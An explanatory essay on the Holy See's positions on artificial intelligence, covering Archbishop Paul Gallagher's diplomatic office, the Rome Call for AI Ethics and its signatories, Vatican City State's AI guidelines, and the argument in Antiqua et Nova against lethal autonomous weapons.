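# Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Rome Call for AI Ethics and the Vatican's positions on AI

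## Who speaks for the Holy See on AI, and with what authority

Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher is Secretary for Relations with States and International Organisations of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. His post corresponds to that of a foreign minister. He and the diplomats under him have presented the Church's positions on artificial intelligence, especially on autonomous weapons, to the United Nations.

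Other parts of the Vatican have also addressed AI. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life issued the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of six principles that companies, governments and religious leaders have signed. In January 2025 the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, came out in May 2026.

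The Vatican's position on AI is spread across texts that have quite different kinds of authority for their audiences, such as a company that signs the Rome Call, a bishop who reads an encyclical and a delegate who hears a speech in Geneva.

### The Holy See, Vatican City State and the UN

In international law, "the Holy See" and "the Vatican" mean different things. UN News' *Diplomacy of the conscience*, a feature on the Church's work at the UN, describes the Holy See as the pope's international sovereignty and Vatican City State as the land that secures it. The Holy See sends ambassadors, makes treaties and speaks at the UN. Vatican City State runs museums, post offices and courts, and has had its own AI rules since 2025.

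The Holy See became a Permanent Observer State at the UN on 6 April 1964. The UN General Assembly's *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004) set out what that status allows. The Holy See's representatives may join the general debate, speak on any agenda item after the last member state on the list, reply to other speakers and circulate papers as official documents without a member state's help. They may co-sponsor a draft resolution only if it refers to the Holy See. They may not put forward candidates or vote, so they can argue for a resolution on autonomous weapons but can't vote for it.

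Despite its observer status, the Holy See can vote at some UN conferences, which matters for weapons treaties. According to the Secretary-General's note on the resolution (United Nations, 2004), the Holy See belongs to at least one of the UN's specialised agencies. It therefore has the same rights as a member state, including a vote, at any UN conference open to "all States". It has also joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the other main disarmament treaties. If governments convened a conference open to all states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, the Holy See could vote on the text.

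### Gallagher's office and the diplomats around him

Pope Francis appointed the English-born Gallagher on 8 November 2014 to succeed Archbishop Dominique Mamberti. O’Connell (2014), writing in the Jesuit magazine *America*, ranked the post third highest in the Vatican. According to a profile by the think tank GLOBSEC, Gallagher worked from 1995 to 2000 in the section he now heads, then represented the Holy See at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg. In January 2004 Pope John Paul II made him nuncio (papal ambassador) to Burundi, weeks after attackers ambushed and killed his predecessor. He became nuncio to Guatemala in 2009 and to Australia in 2012. The Berkley Center's *Paul Richard Gallagher*, a Georgetown University profile, also lists postings in Tanzania, Uruguay and the Philippines.

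Gallagher has served two popes in the post, and his tenure covers the Rome Call, *Antiqua et Nova* and *Magnifica Humanitas*. He was still at work at the end of 2026. *Election cycle will influence when pope heads to US* (Glatz, 2026) reports on his hour with the foreign press in Rome on 27 October, and Catholic Culture's *Archbishop Gallagher urges nations to rediscover courage to negotiate* covers his address to European security ministers in December.

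Gallagher is not, however, the Holy See's most senior diplomat. He runs one section of the Secretariat of State, and Cardinal Pietro Parolin, as Secretary of State, directs the whole. Pope Francis laid down the structure in his 2022 constitution for the Roman Curia, the Church's central administration, which appears in the Holy See Press Office's *Praedicate Evangelium* (2022). The Secretariat has three sections:

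- General Affairs, under an official with the title of Substitute, handles the pope's daily business and encourages the Vatican's departments to work together.
- Relations with States and International Organisations is Gallagher's section. It conducts diplomacy, negotiates agreements and represents the Holy See in intergovernmental bodies. He has two undersecretaries, one of them for multilateral work.
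- Diplomatic Personnel looks after the people in the diplomatic service.

Parolin also addresses AI himself. Catholic Culture's *Papal message encourages wise, responsible reflection on AI* reports that in July 2026 he sent a message in the pope's name to the president of the Chilean bishops' conference. EWTN News' *Cardinal Parolin says nations should work together to face the threats* (2026) reports that at a conference at the Italian Parliament on 16 September, he called for countries to cooperate.

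The nuncios who head the Holy See's missions in New York and Geneva deliver most of its statements on AI at the UN. In Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the Holy See's observer is Archbishop Ettore Balestrero. Pope Francis appointed him on 21 June 2023, and he also covers the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization (Catholic News Agency, *Pope Francis appoints new permanent observer to the UN in Geneva*, 2023). He has addressed the expert group on autonomous weapons (Merlo, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024).

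Archbishop Gabriele Caccia left the New York post for Washington in March 2026 (Holy See Press Office, *Resignations and Appointments*, 2026). On 25 July, the Holy See Press Office (2026) announced Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, until then nuncio in the United Arab Emirates and Yemen, as the new observer. In October 2024, the Holy See Mission to the UN in New York urged governments to write rules that would keep lethal autonomous weapons under human control.

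Sometimes Gallagher's own staff travel from Rome. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) covers a statement to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that February. *Holy See* (2026), from the Catholic news site Nhip Cau Tam Giao, identifies the speaker as Msgr. Daniel Pacho, the undersecretary for multilateral work. In July another Vatican diplomat addressed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI*. Gallagher's section represents the Holy See in such bodies, so a statement by Balestrero or Pacho is as much the Holy See's position as a speech by Gallagher, although Gallagher's speeches get more attention because of his rank.

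### Which texts bind whom

Vatican texts on AI vary in religious authority and legal force, and a text with much of one can have little of the other.

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) is an encyclical, a letter from the pope himself, so it has more authority than any other Vatican document on AI. Catholics owe its teaching their assent even where it defines no dogma, but it places no legal duty on governments or software companies.

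*Antiqua et Nova* ranks below it. Two Vatican offices wrote the note and Pope Francis approved it, so it shares in papal teaching authority but remains the work of those offices. It is addressed primarily to people who hand on the faith, though it is also meant for a wider audience. It cannot create law, because Article 30 of *Praedicate Evangelium* bars offices of the Curia from issuing laws or general decrees with legal force.

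Gallagher's speeches and the missions' statements are acts of foreign policy. They commit the Holy See before other governments, as any foreign ministry's statements commit its state. A Catholic who disagrees with the call for a moratorium on autonomous weapons (an agreed halt while states negotiate rules) disagrees with the Holy See's diplomacy, which is less serious than rejecting the teaching behind it. The statements do not bind other states, which would be bound only by a treaty they had joined.

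The Rome Call carries the least authority of these texts. The Pontifical Academy for Life issued it, and its signatories are bound only by their word. But it reaches groups that the other texts do not, such as technology companies, which can sign a pledge but have no reason to submit to a doctrinal note.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Example on AI | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclical | The pope | *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) | Catholics, as papal teaching |
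| Doctrinal note | Offices of the Curia, with the pope's approval | *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) | Catholics, with less weight than an encyclical |
| Diplomatic statement | The Secretariat of State and its missions | Gallagher's speeches | The Holy See, as its stated policy |
| Voluntary pledge | Pontifical Academy for Life | Rome Call (2020) | Signatories, by their word only |
| Law of Vatican City State | The State's legislature | AI guidelines (in force 2025) | The State's own bodies, staff and contractors, by law |

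The state law in the last row is hard to rank below the others because it has full legal force, but it applies almost nowhere and contains no teaching that Catholics elsewhere must accept.

Under Articles 29 and 49 of the apostolic constitution *Praedicate Evangelium*, a Curia office must get clearance from the Secretariat of State before publishing anything on international affairs. Gallagher's section is responsible for granting it. *Antiqua et Nova* discusses war, so the rule, read literally, required clearance for it. The rule did not apply to the Rome Call, which appeared two years before the constitution.

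### The rules for Vatican City State

Vatican City State's AI law is the *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a decree of the Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State dated 16 December 2024 and in force since 1 January 2025. *Vatican also has guidelines on artificial intelligence* (Tridente, 2025) explains that the commission is the State's legislature. The Governorate, the State's executive, had never regulated AI before, and it presented the guidelines as an answer to Pope Francis's appeal for sound AI policy at the G7 summit of June 2024.

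Article 4 prohibits seven practices. Nobody under the decree may use AI:

- to draw general conclusions about human beings that lead to discrimination against a person;
- to manipulate people subliminally in ways that can harm them physically or psychologically;
- in a form that shuts out people with disabilities;
- to create social inequalities that degrade human dignity;
- to endanger the State's security or public order and encourage crime;
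- for purposes at odds with the pope's mission or the integrity of the Church;
- in any other way that conflicts with the guidelines.

Other articles set rules for particular kinds of work. Courts may use AI to organise their work and search case law and scholarship, but only a magistrate may interpret the law, weigh evidence and decide cases. Patients of the State's health service have a right to know when it uses AI in their care. An official who relies on AI in an administrative procedure remains solely responsible for the outcome. AI-made text, images and music must carry the label "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI.

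Davide Giordano, who works in the Governorate's computing department, has defended the guidelines as practical rules rather than a symbolic gesture, according to the Governorate of Vatican City State's *Conference on “AI & Faith Dialogues”*. He is plainly right about the courts, since a judge can tell whether a machine has decided a case. The broader prohibitions are harder to apply. Article 4 gives no test for when a system "creates" inequality, and it sets no penalty for any of the seven practices. The drafters left much of the detail to later laws, including everything on security.

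A Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Governorate's Secretary General, prepares those laws. Its five members are two lawyers, two computing officials and one security official, and they serve for three years. They also give opinions on proposed uses of AI, watch for risks and report every six months on AI's effects in the State. Sister Raffaella Petrini, President of the Governorate, has named the members, according to the Governorate of Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

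The decree covers the Governorate's departments, staff, suppliers and contractors, the State's scientific bodies and its courts. It applies on Vatican territory and to the Governorate's activities in certain Church properties in Italy with special status under the Lateran Treaty. It does not cover the whole Roman Curia, a limit that Catholic World Report's *A look at Vatican City’s new artificial intelligence law* (2025) also stressed. It therefore does not apply to Gallagher's staff, and it does not affect what the Holy See asks of other governments.

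### The Inter-Dicasterial Commission on AI

In May 2026, Leo XIV approved a separate body for the Curia itself, the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence (a dicastery is a Vatican department). Its founding text is a rescript, a written record of a decision the pope gives in an audience. Cardinal Michael Czerny signed it on 12 May. He was then head of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which deals with justice, migration and the environment.

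*Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026) lists seven members: the dicasteries for Integral Human Development, the Doctrine of the Faith, Culture and Education, and Communication, and the pontifical academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences. The members therefore include both the dicasteries that issued *Antiqua et Nova* and the academy behind the Rome Call. The Secretariat of State is not on the list, and adding it would require the pope's approval.

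Czerny's old department leads the commission for a renewable one-year term, after which the pope hands the task to another member. The lead office has to help the members cooperate and share information about their AI projects, including policies for using AI within the Holy See. The rescript gives the commission no power to issue rules or speak to governments.

The diplomats have access to the commission through the Secretariat of State, one of three additional bodies listed as observers in the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the commission's official page. The other two are the Governorate and the Secretariat for the Economy. Sister Alessandra Smerilli became head of the dicastery on 1 September, as the dicastery's *Sister Alessandra Smerilli is the new Prefect* (2026) had announced, and she has asked Czerny to continue coordinating the commission.

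Gallagher's colleagues can therefore hear what the doctrinal and academic offices are planning, and those offices can hear from them, but the diplomats are not among the members who set the commission's work. The commission's members, however, would need clearance from Gallagher's section to publish a text on autonomous weapons. For a speech on the same subject, *Praedicate Evangelium* has his section draw on other departments only "when appropriate". Parolin can also raise AI at the regular meetings of department heads, which he convenes.

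For now, much of the coherence comes from officials drawing on the same texts. Balestrero cited Pope Francis's message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, on AI, when he spoke in Geneva that year. The commission's members returned to that message and to the Rome Call when they first met on 17 June 2026, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026).

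The commission has been slow to go further. InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) quotes Cardinal Czerny in December as admitting that "we are just getting started". The members meet about once a month and are planning a website and guidelines for the Curia and local churches on using AI. Those plans do not cover weapons, which leaves the Secretariat of State to set the Holy See's position on them.

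## Algorethics and the Rome Call: principles that companies adopt voluntarily

The central idea of the Rome Call is algorethics, which means building moral principles into AI systems while people are still designing them.

### What algorethics means

The word "algorethics" combines "algorithm" and "ethics". Its best-known advocate is Father Paolo Benanti, who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. According to ThinkND's *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4*, a University of Notre Dame podcast, the term has been developing since 2018 and covers issues such as bias in data and the accountability of algorithms.

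Pope Francis (2020) defined algorethics as "the ethical development of algorithms" in *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, an address that Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, read for him on 28 February 2020. Its aim was "a competent and shared review" of how people bring technology into their relationships. Francis wanted the review to be shared because he thought trusting the moral sense of researchers and developers was not enough. He asked for "intermediate social bodies" to represent users and educators as well. Algorethics would also bring four principles of Catholic social teaching into technology: the dignity of the person, justice, solidarity and subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the most local body that can handle them).

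Paglia explained the emphasis on design in his own speech that day. In *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*, Paglia (2020) argued that once a product is "built and in the box", people can only try to regulate its use, and an appeal to ethics is almost useless. He wanted ethics to enter with the choice of which projects to fund, and to stay through research, production and distribution. For example, if a bank trains a lending model on its own past decisions, many of them unfair, telling loan officers to treat applicants fairly comes too late, because the unfairness is already in the model. The bank needed to ask which data to use, and whether to build the model at all, before training it.

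Algorethics depends on the willingness of people inside a company, whereas a regulator or court can enforce AI law against a company that disagrees with it. Algorethics also differs from technical safety work. Safety researchers look for ways to make a system pursue the goals its developers chose, and to test whether it does, while algorethics is about which goals developers ought to choose and who should have a say. A team could succeed completely at the technical task and still build a system that reliably pursues a bad goal.

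In practice the two kinds of work overlap. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on recommender systems (the software that picks which videos, posts or products to show people), links the Rome Call to value alignment, or getting AI to act on human values. It concludes that turning the principles into design methods is a significant challenge, partly because values differ so much between societies. It also criticises a consensus-based model of alignment, because AI might then behave inconsistently across the world. The Rome Call is open to the same criticism because its drafters proposed "seeking a consensus" among politicians, UN agencies, academics and campaigners on which principles to build in.

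### The signing and the text

Five people signed the Rome Call on 28 February 2020, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories*: Paglia, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, IBM's executive vice president John Kelly III, Qu Dongyu of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and Italy's innovation minister, Paola Pisano. The foundation, which Francis established in April 2021 to promote the pledge, lists David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, only as a speaker, but Kahn's *Fortune* article *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (2020) counted him as a signatory. In the week of the signing, the Holy See's Bambino Gesù children's hospital announced a project with IBM to build a medical research database using AI, Catholic News Agency reported.

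The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a short document in three parts. The part on ethics starts from the equal dignity and rights of all human beings, in the words of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It says that technology must include everyone, serve the good of each person and care for the planet, and that people must know when they are dealing with a machine. The part on education covers new school curricula, lifelong learning, help for people with disabilities and offline services for the elderly. The part on rights proposes a "duty of explanation", so that people can learn the logic and purpose of decision-making algorithms. It also supports new regulation of technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

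The Rome Call lists its six principles at the end, with a line for each. *The call*, a summary on the RenAIssance Foundation's website, words some of them quite differently.

- Transparency: AI systems must "in principle" be explainable. The summary drops the qualification and requires systems to be understandable to everyone. Kahn pointed out that people find some of the most effective algorithms extremely hard to interpret, and that the signed text leaves open who must be able to follow the explanation.
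- Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit. A voice assistant that fails for people with a speech impairment would fall short, even if nobody meant to exclude them. The summary has a narrower rule against discrimination.
- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must "proceed with responsibility and transparency". The summary is stricter here, since someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does.
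- Impartiality: nobody should create bias or act on it. The text has no measure of bias, though measures can conflict. A hiring tool that selects men and women at equal rates may not be the one that treats equally qualified applicants alike.
- Reliability: systems must work reliably. As Kahn noted, AI researchers disagree about what standard to use.
- Security and privacy: systems must work securely and respect the privacy of "users". The principle does not mention anyone else, such as a passer-by whom a camera records.

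### What a signatory undertakes

The signed text sets out principles but commits its sponsors to very little. They "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics nationally and internationally, which a company could do by sending someone to conferences.

According to the RenAIssance Foundation's website summary, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. Its *Join Us* page requires an organisation to make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them in its field, report on what it has done and publicise the Call. The organisation must also have no record of policies or actions incompatible with the principles. In return, it joins a network and the foundation displays the organisation's endorsement online.

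Neither the signed text nor the joining conditions assign anyone to check those reports. They contain no deadline, no penalty for breaking a principle and no procedure for expelling a signatory. The foundation could presumably remove a company's name from its website, but it has no stated criteria for doing so. The condition about past conduct applies to organisations that want to join, and nothing on the page extends it to existing signatories.

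The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), which covers October 2022 to October 2023, also contains little evidence that the reporting duty was being met. It describes conferences, new signatures and a study of AI in migration, but not how Microsoft, IBM or any other signatory had applied the principles.

### Who has joined since 2020

Much of the early growth in signatories came from universities and religious bodies. Eight universities signed at a summit at Notre Dame in October 2022. According to the mission report, three men signed as representatives of the Abrahamic religions on 10 January 2023: Paglia, Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, who represented the head of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace.

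Chuck Robbins, chief executive of the network equipment company Cisco, signed the Rome Call on the company's behalf on 24 April 2024 (the Vatican, *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2024). Six days later the Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, signed for the Church of England (Vatican News, *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome Call for AI ethics*, 2024).

The largest religious signing took place in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists Buddhism, Shinto, Confucianism, Hinduism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith among the traditions represented. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports sixteen new signatories from eleven religions. Because 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religion, the organisers described the Rome Call as representative of most people. That overstates the case, since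 a religious leader's signature is poor evidence of what millions of believers think about AI, or of whether they have heard of the document.

According to the Vatican, Benanti presented an addendum on generative AI on 9 July, the day before the Hiroshima signing. He called for governance that developers and others would keep revising. This was a sensible addition to the Rome Call, which predates ChatGPT by more than two years.

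The chipmaker Qualcomm signed the Rome Call on 13 June 2025 (RenAIssance Foundation's *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025)), and the business software company Salesforce followed on 27 October (RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025)). In January 2026 the RenAIssance Foundation added the Roya Institute for Global Justice and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, a Muslim organisation, to its civil society supporters. Its news page lists no company signing after Salesforce, but the foundation announced a cooperation agreement between the academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace on 16 November 2026.

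Most of the companies that build the leading AI models appear not to have signed the Rome Call. Kahn noted in 2020 that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed. When Salesforce joined, the foundation listed Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the global technology leaders that had already signed. It would probably have named Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic if any of them had. Their absence is a problem for a pledge about design, because many of the choices Paglia wanted ethics to shape are made by the company that trains the model. Cisco can decide how to secure a network, and Salesforce can decide what to build on top of a model, but neither decision changes how that model is trained.

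### Would the principles forbid a machine that selects people to kill?

Suppose an army commissions a system that selects individual enemy fighters and attacks them without human approval. Its engineers can explain every selection. It applies the same criteria to people of every race and religion, almost never misidentifies anyone and resists hacking. A named general accepts responsibility for whatever it does.

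The system is transparent, impartial and reliable. It also meets the principle of responsibility, even in the foundation's stricter wording, because the general is accountable for the deaths. Neither version of the principle requires a person to make the decision. The system would have to watch its targets closely, but this does not violate the privacy principle, which protects only the users, in this case the soldiers.

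The Rome Call's impartiality principle does not resolve the problem. Under that principle, people safeguard "human dignity" by avoiding bias, and this system is already unbiased.

Only inclusion causes real trouble. Developers must consider the needs of all human beings so that everyone can benefit, and the man whom the system kills does not benefit. Taken that literally, though, the principle would rule out any weapon with AI in it, and it is hard to believe that every signatory understood it that way. Microsoft had recently won JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Kahn observed that some of the military work involved, such as using drones for targeted killings, might not sit easily with the Vatican's principles. (The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021.)

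The earlier parts of the Rome Call provide a better argument against the system. They require AI to "serve and protect human beings" and technological progress to have the good of every human being at its heart. They also describe AI systems as tools to "build and maintain international peace". A machine for killing people is hard to reconcile with these aims. Still, a defence ministry would answer that the weapon protects its own civilians and keeps the peace by deterring an attack. The text offers no way to settle the dispute, since it never mentions weapons or the use of force.

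The Rome Call gives a conscientious signatory good grounds for refusing to build the system, but does not forbid it. An explicit ban would need a further rule requiring a human to make the decision to kill. The Holy See's diplomats are asking governments to adopt that rule, and the case for it rests on a view of machines that the Rome Call barely develops.

### Do companies keep such codes?

Ethical codes for AI have drawn blunt criticism from inside the Church. Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, told reporters on 18 May 2026 that guidelines by themselves are "a cold code of regulations" and that profit-driven technology giants "would manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it as they please". Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026) reports that he compared such codes to charters of human rights, which he found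 beautiful, and asked who had abided by them.

Staglianò was talking about codes in general, not the Rome Call in particular. But Paglia had used the same comparison at the signing to make the opposite point. For him, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a moral leap made after the Second World War, and the Rome Call was a chance to make one before the next disaster. Staglianò's argument goes too far, since people break laws as well, and a charter that governments violate still gives their victims something to appeal to. His own remedy, a change in the human heart, would be no easier to enforce than a code. However, governments later backed the Universal Declaration with binding treaties and, in some regions, courts, while the Rome Call has no comparable backing.

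In September 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the same academy that "an exclusively ethical approach" to AI was not enough. He argued that ethics needs an account of what a human being is; his concern was not enforcement.

Academic critics of corporate codes often call them "ethics washing", meaning that companies use them to look responsible and hold off regulation. Kahn reported that some critics made a similar charge against the Partnership on AI, whose members included Microsoft and IBM, accusing it of using its influence to water down government rules. He also reported complaints that earlier codes were vague and avoided outright prohibitions, including on autonomous weapons.

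Another reason to doubt that signing changed much is that the first companies had similar principles of their own. IBM has presented the six principles as already part of its Principles for Trust and Transparency. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a collection of critical essays, cites Microsoft's own AI principles and a set published in 2018 by Google, which does not appear to have signed the Rome Call. If signatories and non-signatories profess similar principles, it is hard to predict how a company will behave from whether it signed.

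The companies' statements about their conduct do not show whether the Rome Call changed it. In 2020 Kelly said that IBM did not provide its technology to just anyone who would pay for it, and Microsoft said that it would never sell facial recognition for government surveillance. Kahn noted that neither had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud services, where much of the risk lay. A year later, in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Building momentum on the ethical approach towards artificial intelligence*, IBM described a central governance framework and procedures for assessing risk. These efforts are real and probably expensive, but to credit the Rome Call with them, one would want an example of a product that IBM dropped or redesigned because it had signed.

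The Rome Call's promoters reply that critics expect the pledge to do something it was never meant to do. Piccione (2023), in *Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms*, quotes a description of algorethics as "an orientation and guide" and not "an instrument of containment". Paglia called the first signatures "a starting point" and said that joining would affect companies' costs, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). His successor, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, welcomed Salesforce because a company with its resources could put ethics into practice and not just state "abstract ethical principles". In May 2026 he said that current debates about AI and work gave the Rome Call "very strong confirmation" (RenAIssance Foundation's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026)).

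The reply is fair but incomplete. The drafters never offered the pledge as a substitute for law, and they wrote that in some cases legal regulations are "absolutely indispensable". A shared vocabulary may also give engineers something to cite when they object to a project. But a guide helps only companies that want guidance, and the critics are worried about those that don't. Francis recognized this problem on the day of the signing, when he warned against relying on developers' moral sense. The Rome Call's joining conditions still rely on companies to report on themselves.

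## Why a machine may not make moral decisions: the argument of Antiqua et Nova

The Rome Call contains no rule against weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) opposes such weapons in paragraph 100, and its earlier paragraphs explain why a person has to make the decision.

*Antiqua et nova anthropology and social ethics for our technological future*, by the social ethicist Alexander Filipović, describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican offices had been saying about AI for several years. Paragraph 100 consists largely of quotations from Pope Francis's message for the 2024 World Day of Peace and his speech to the G7 that June. The drafters' main contribution was to place those quotations within an account of human intelligence.

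### Two meanings of "intelligence"

According to paragraph 10 of *Antiqua et Nova*, "intelligence" refers to a faculty of the whole person when applied to humans, but is understood "functionally" when applied to AI, by the tasks a system performs. *Antiqua et Nova* gives the example of the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, however the machine produces its answers. It concludes in paragraph 12 that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think". Tornielli (2025) agrees in *AI*, an article in the Vatican newspaper, and calls the name "artificial intelligence" misleading.

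*Antiqua et Nova* takes its account of human intelligence largely from Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian. Paragraph 14 distinguishes *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, from *ratio*, reasoning step by step. A person uses *intellectus* to see at once that tormenting a prisoner is wrong, and *ratio* to work out what a complicated contract requires. AI, which paragraph 31 confines to a "logical-mathematical framework", resembles *ratio* at most.

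Human intelligence also depends on having a body. Body and soul form a single nature (paragraph 16), and people learn from experiences such as an illness or a reconciliation (paragraph 33). They learn with and through others, so a friend who knows the right word to say is showing intelligence too (paragraphs 18 and 27). The mind also seeks truth beyond what is useful and guides a person's actions towards the good (paragraphs 21 and 28).

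The point about the body is weaker than it looks. Paragraph 31 contrasts human development with AI "lacking a physical body", but engineers can put AI into a robot with cameras and touch sensors. To keep the contrast, Antiqua et Nova would have to argue that a robot does not experience anything through its body, which is much harder to establish than that AI has no body.

### The argument in four steps

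The drafters never set out their case as a formal proof. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Decisions over life and death require moral judgement, which means seeking the good in a particular situation under the guidance of conscience (paragraphs 39 and 100).
2. Only persons have moral judgement. Between a human and a machine, only the human is "truly a moral agent" (paragraph 39).
3. Responsibility for an act must rest with someone who can answer for it, and only a person can (paragraphs 44 and 111).
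4. Therefore nobody may hand a decision over life and death to a machine (paragraph 100 on weapons and paragraph 74 on medical treatment).

Paragraph 100 applies this argument to lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. It calls them a "cause for grave ethical concern" because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. The paragraph repeats Francis's call for a ban on their use and his rule that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

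The word "choose" makes that rule strict. In paragraph 46, Antiqua et Nova quotes another line from the same G7 speech, in which Francis allowed that machines make a "technical choice" among possibilities, while only human beings decide in their hearts. An army might therefore claim that its weapon merely chose a target and that the general made the decision. Paragraph 100 rules out that defence because it forbids the machine even to choose.

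### Do all life-and-death decisions need moral judgement?

*Antiqua et Nova* states in paragraph 74 that decisions about treatment should "never be delegated to AI". Read literally, this would rule out an implanted defibrillator that used AI to recognise a dangerous heartbeat. Implanted defibrillators already shock failing hearts without a doctor's approval, and nobody thinks they should wait for it.

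The drafters could reply that the doctor and patient made the decision when they agreed to the implant, and that the device only carries it out. This is a good reply, but a general could similarly say that he made the decision and the weapon carried out his order.

The cases differ because the patient consented and the device serves him, while the man whom the weapon kills did not consent. Whether anyone may kill him can also change after the general has given the order, since he may drop his rifle, collapse from a wound or turn out to be a farmer. Somebody has to judge what such changes mean, so the need for moral judgement is clearest where the relevant facts can change after the last human decision.

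### The functionalist objection

Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. *Against Coercion* (2026) explains that, on this view, the same mental state could exist in a human brain, a Martian brain or an AI system if it played the same role in each. Suppose a weapon detects that a fighter is trying to surrender, gives that fact its proper weight, holds fire and can explain why, all as reliably as the best officers. A functionalist will ask what more moral judgement requires.

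Antiqua et Nova says in footnote 10 that even if a future artificial general intelligence (a system able to perform any task within human intelligence) appeared truly intelligent, it would "still remain functional in nature". This begs the question against functionalists, who think that human minds are functional in nature too.

Their remark that the Turing test ignores how a machine produces its answers is more useful. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on interpreting AI performance, likewise concludes that a system can imitate a cognitive capacity without working on the same principles. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) argues that two systems may behave identically although only one of them understands anything. For example, an officer might spare a man because he understands what surrender is, while a program matches raised hands to a pattern. Both would hold fire if the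 man raised his hands, but only the officer would if the man surrendered in a way that didn't fit the program's pattern.

These replies count against the idea that the right behaviour is enough, but less so against functionalism, which also concerns what goes on inside a system. *Against Coercion* holds that an AI whose internal states were functionally identical to human beliefs and desires would have beliefs and desires. *Antiqua et Nova* blurs the difference by using the Turing test, which assesses only behaviour, as its example of the functional view.

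A stronger reply starts from paragraph 39, which describes a moral agent as someone who acts freely and accepts the consequences. On this view, moral judgement involves more than reaching the right verdict. An officer who orders a wrongful killing can feel remorse, make amends and go to prison. An army can delete a program, but this would not be a punishment because the program has nothing to lose. Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, likewise objects to giving the power to kill to a machine that has no conscience or understanding of human dignity. A functionalist can still answer that a future machine might have something to lose. *Antiqua et Nova* holds that intellect and free will belong to the soul (paragraph 17), but a government has no reason to accept that premise.

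The Holy See can argue against these weapons without proving that machines can never have moral judgement. Antiqua et Nova makes the more modest claim, in paragraph 32, that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". That is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to let a machine decide to kill. Because the claim is about current systems, new evidence could one day overturn it, whereas no evidence could overturn the footnote's claim.

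In a commentary for AI and Faith, a writer who has worked in Silicon Valley argues that *Antiqua et Nova* treats AI as a tool and misses its "evolving forms of agency". This criticism is only partly fair. *Antiqua et Nova* recognises in paragraph 3 that AI makes certain choices autonomously, and in paragraph 45 that people may lose some of their control over it, but it denies that this autonomy makes a system morally responsible.

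### Can a commander answer for what a machine does?

Paragraph 44 places "ultimate responsibility" for decisions made using AI on the human decision-makers and calls for accountability at each stage. Paragraph 111 quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

The general who accepts responsibility for everything his weapon does seems to meet the demand for a responsible person. Antiqua et Nova supports him in paragraph 46, which states that people who rely on AI remain responsible for the power they have delegated. But if responsibility stays with the person who delegates, the need for a responsible person is not enough alone to rule out delegation.

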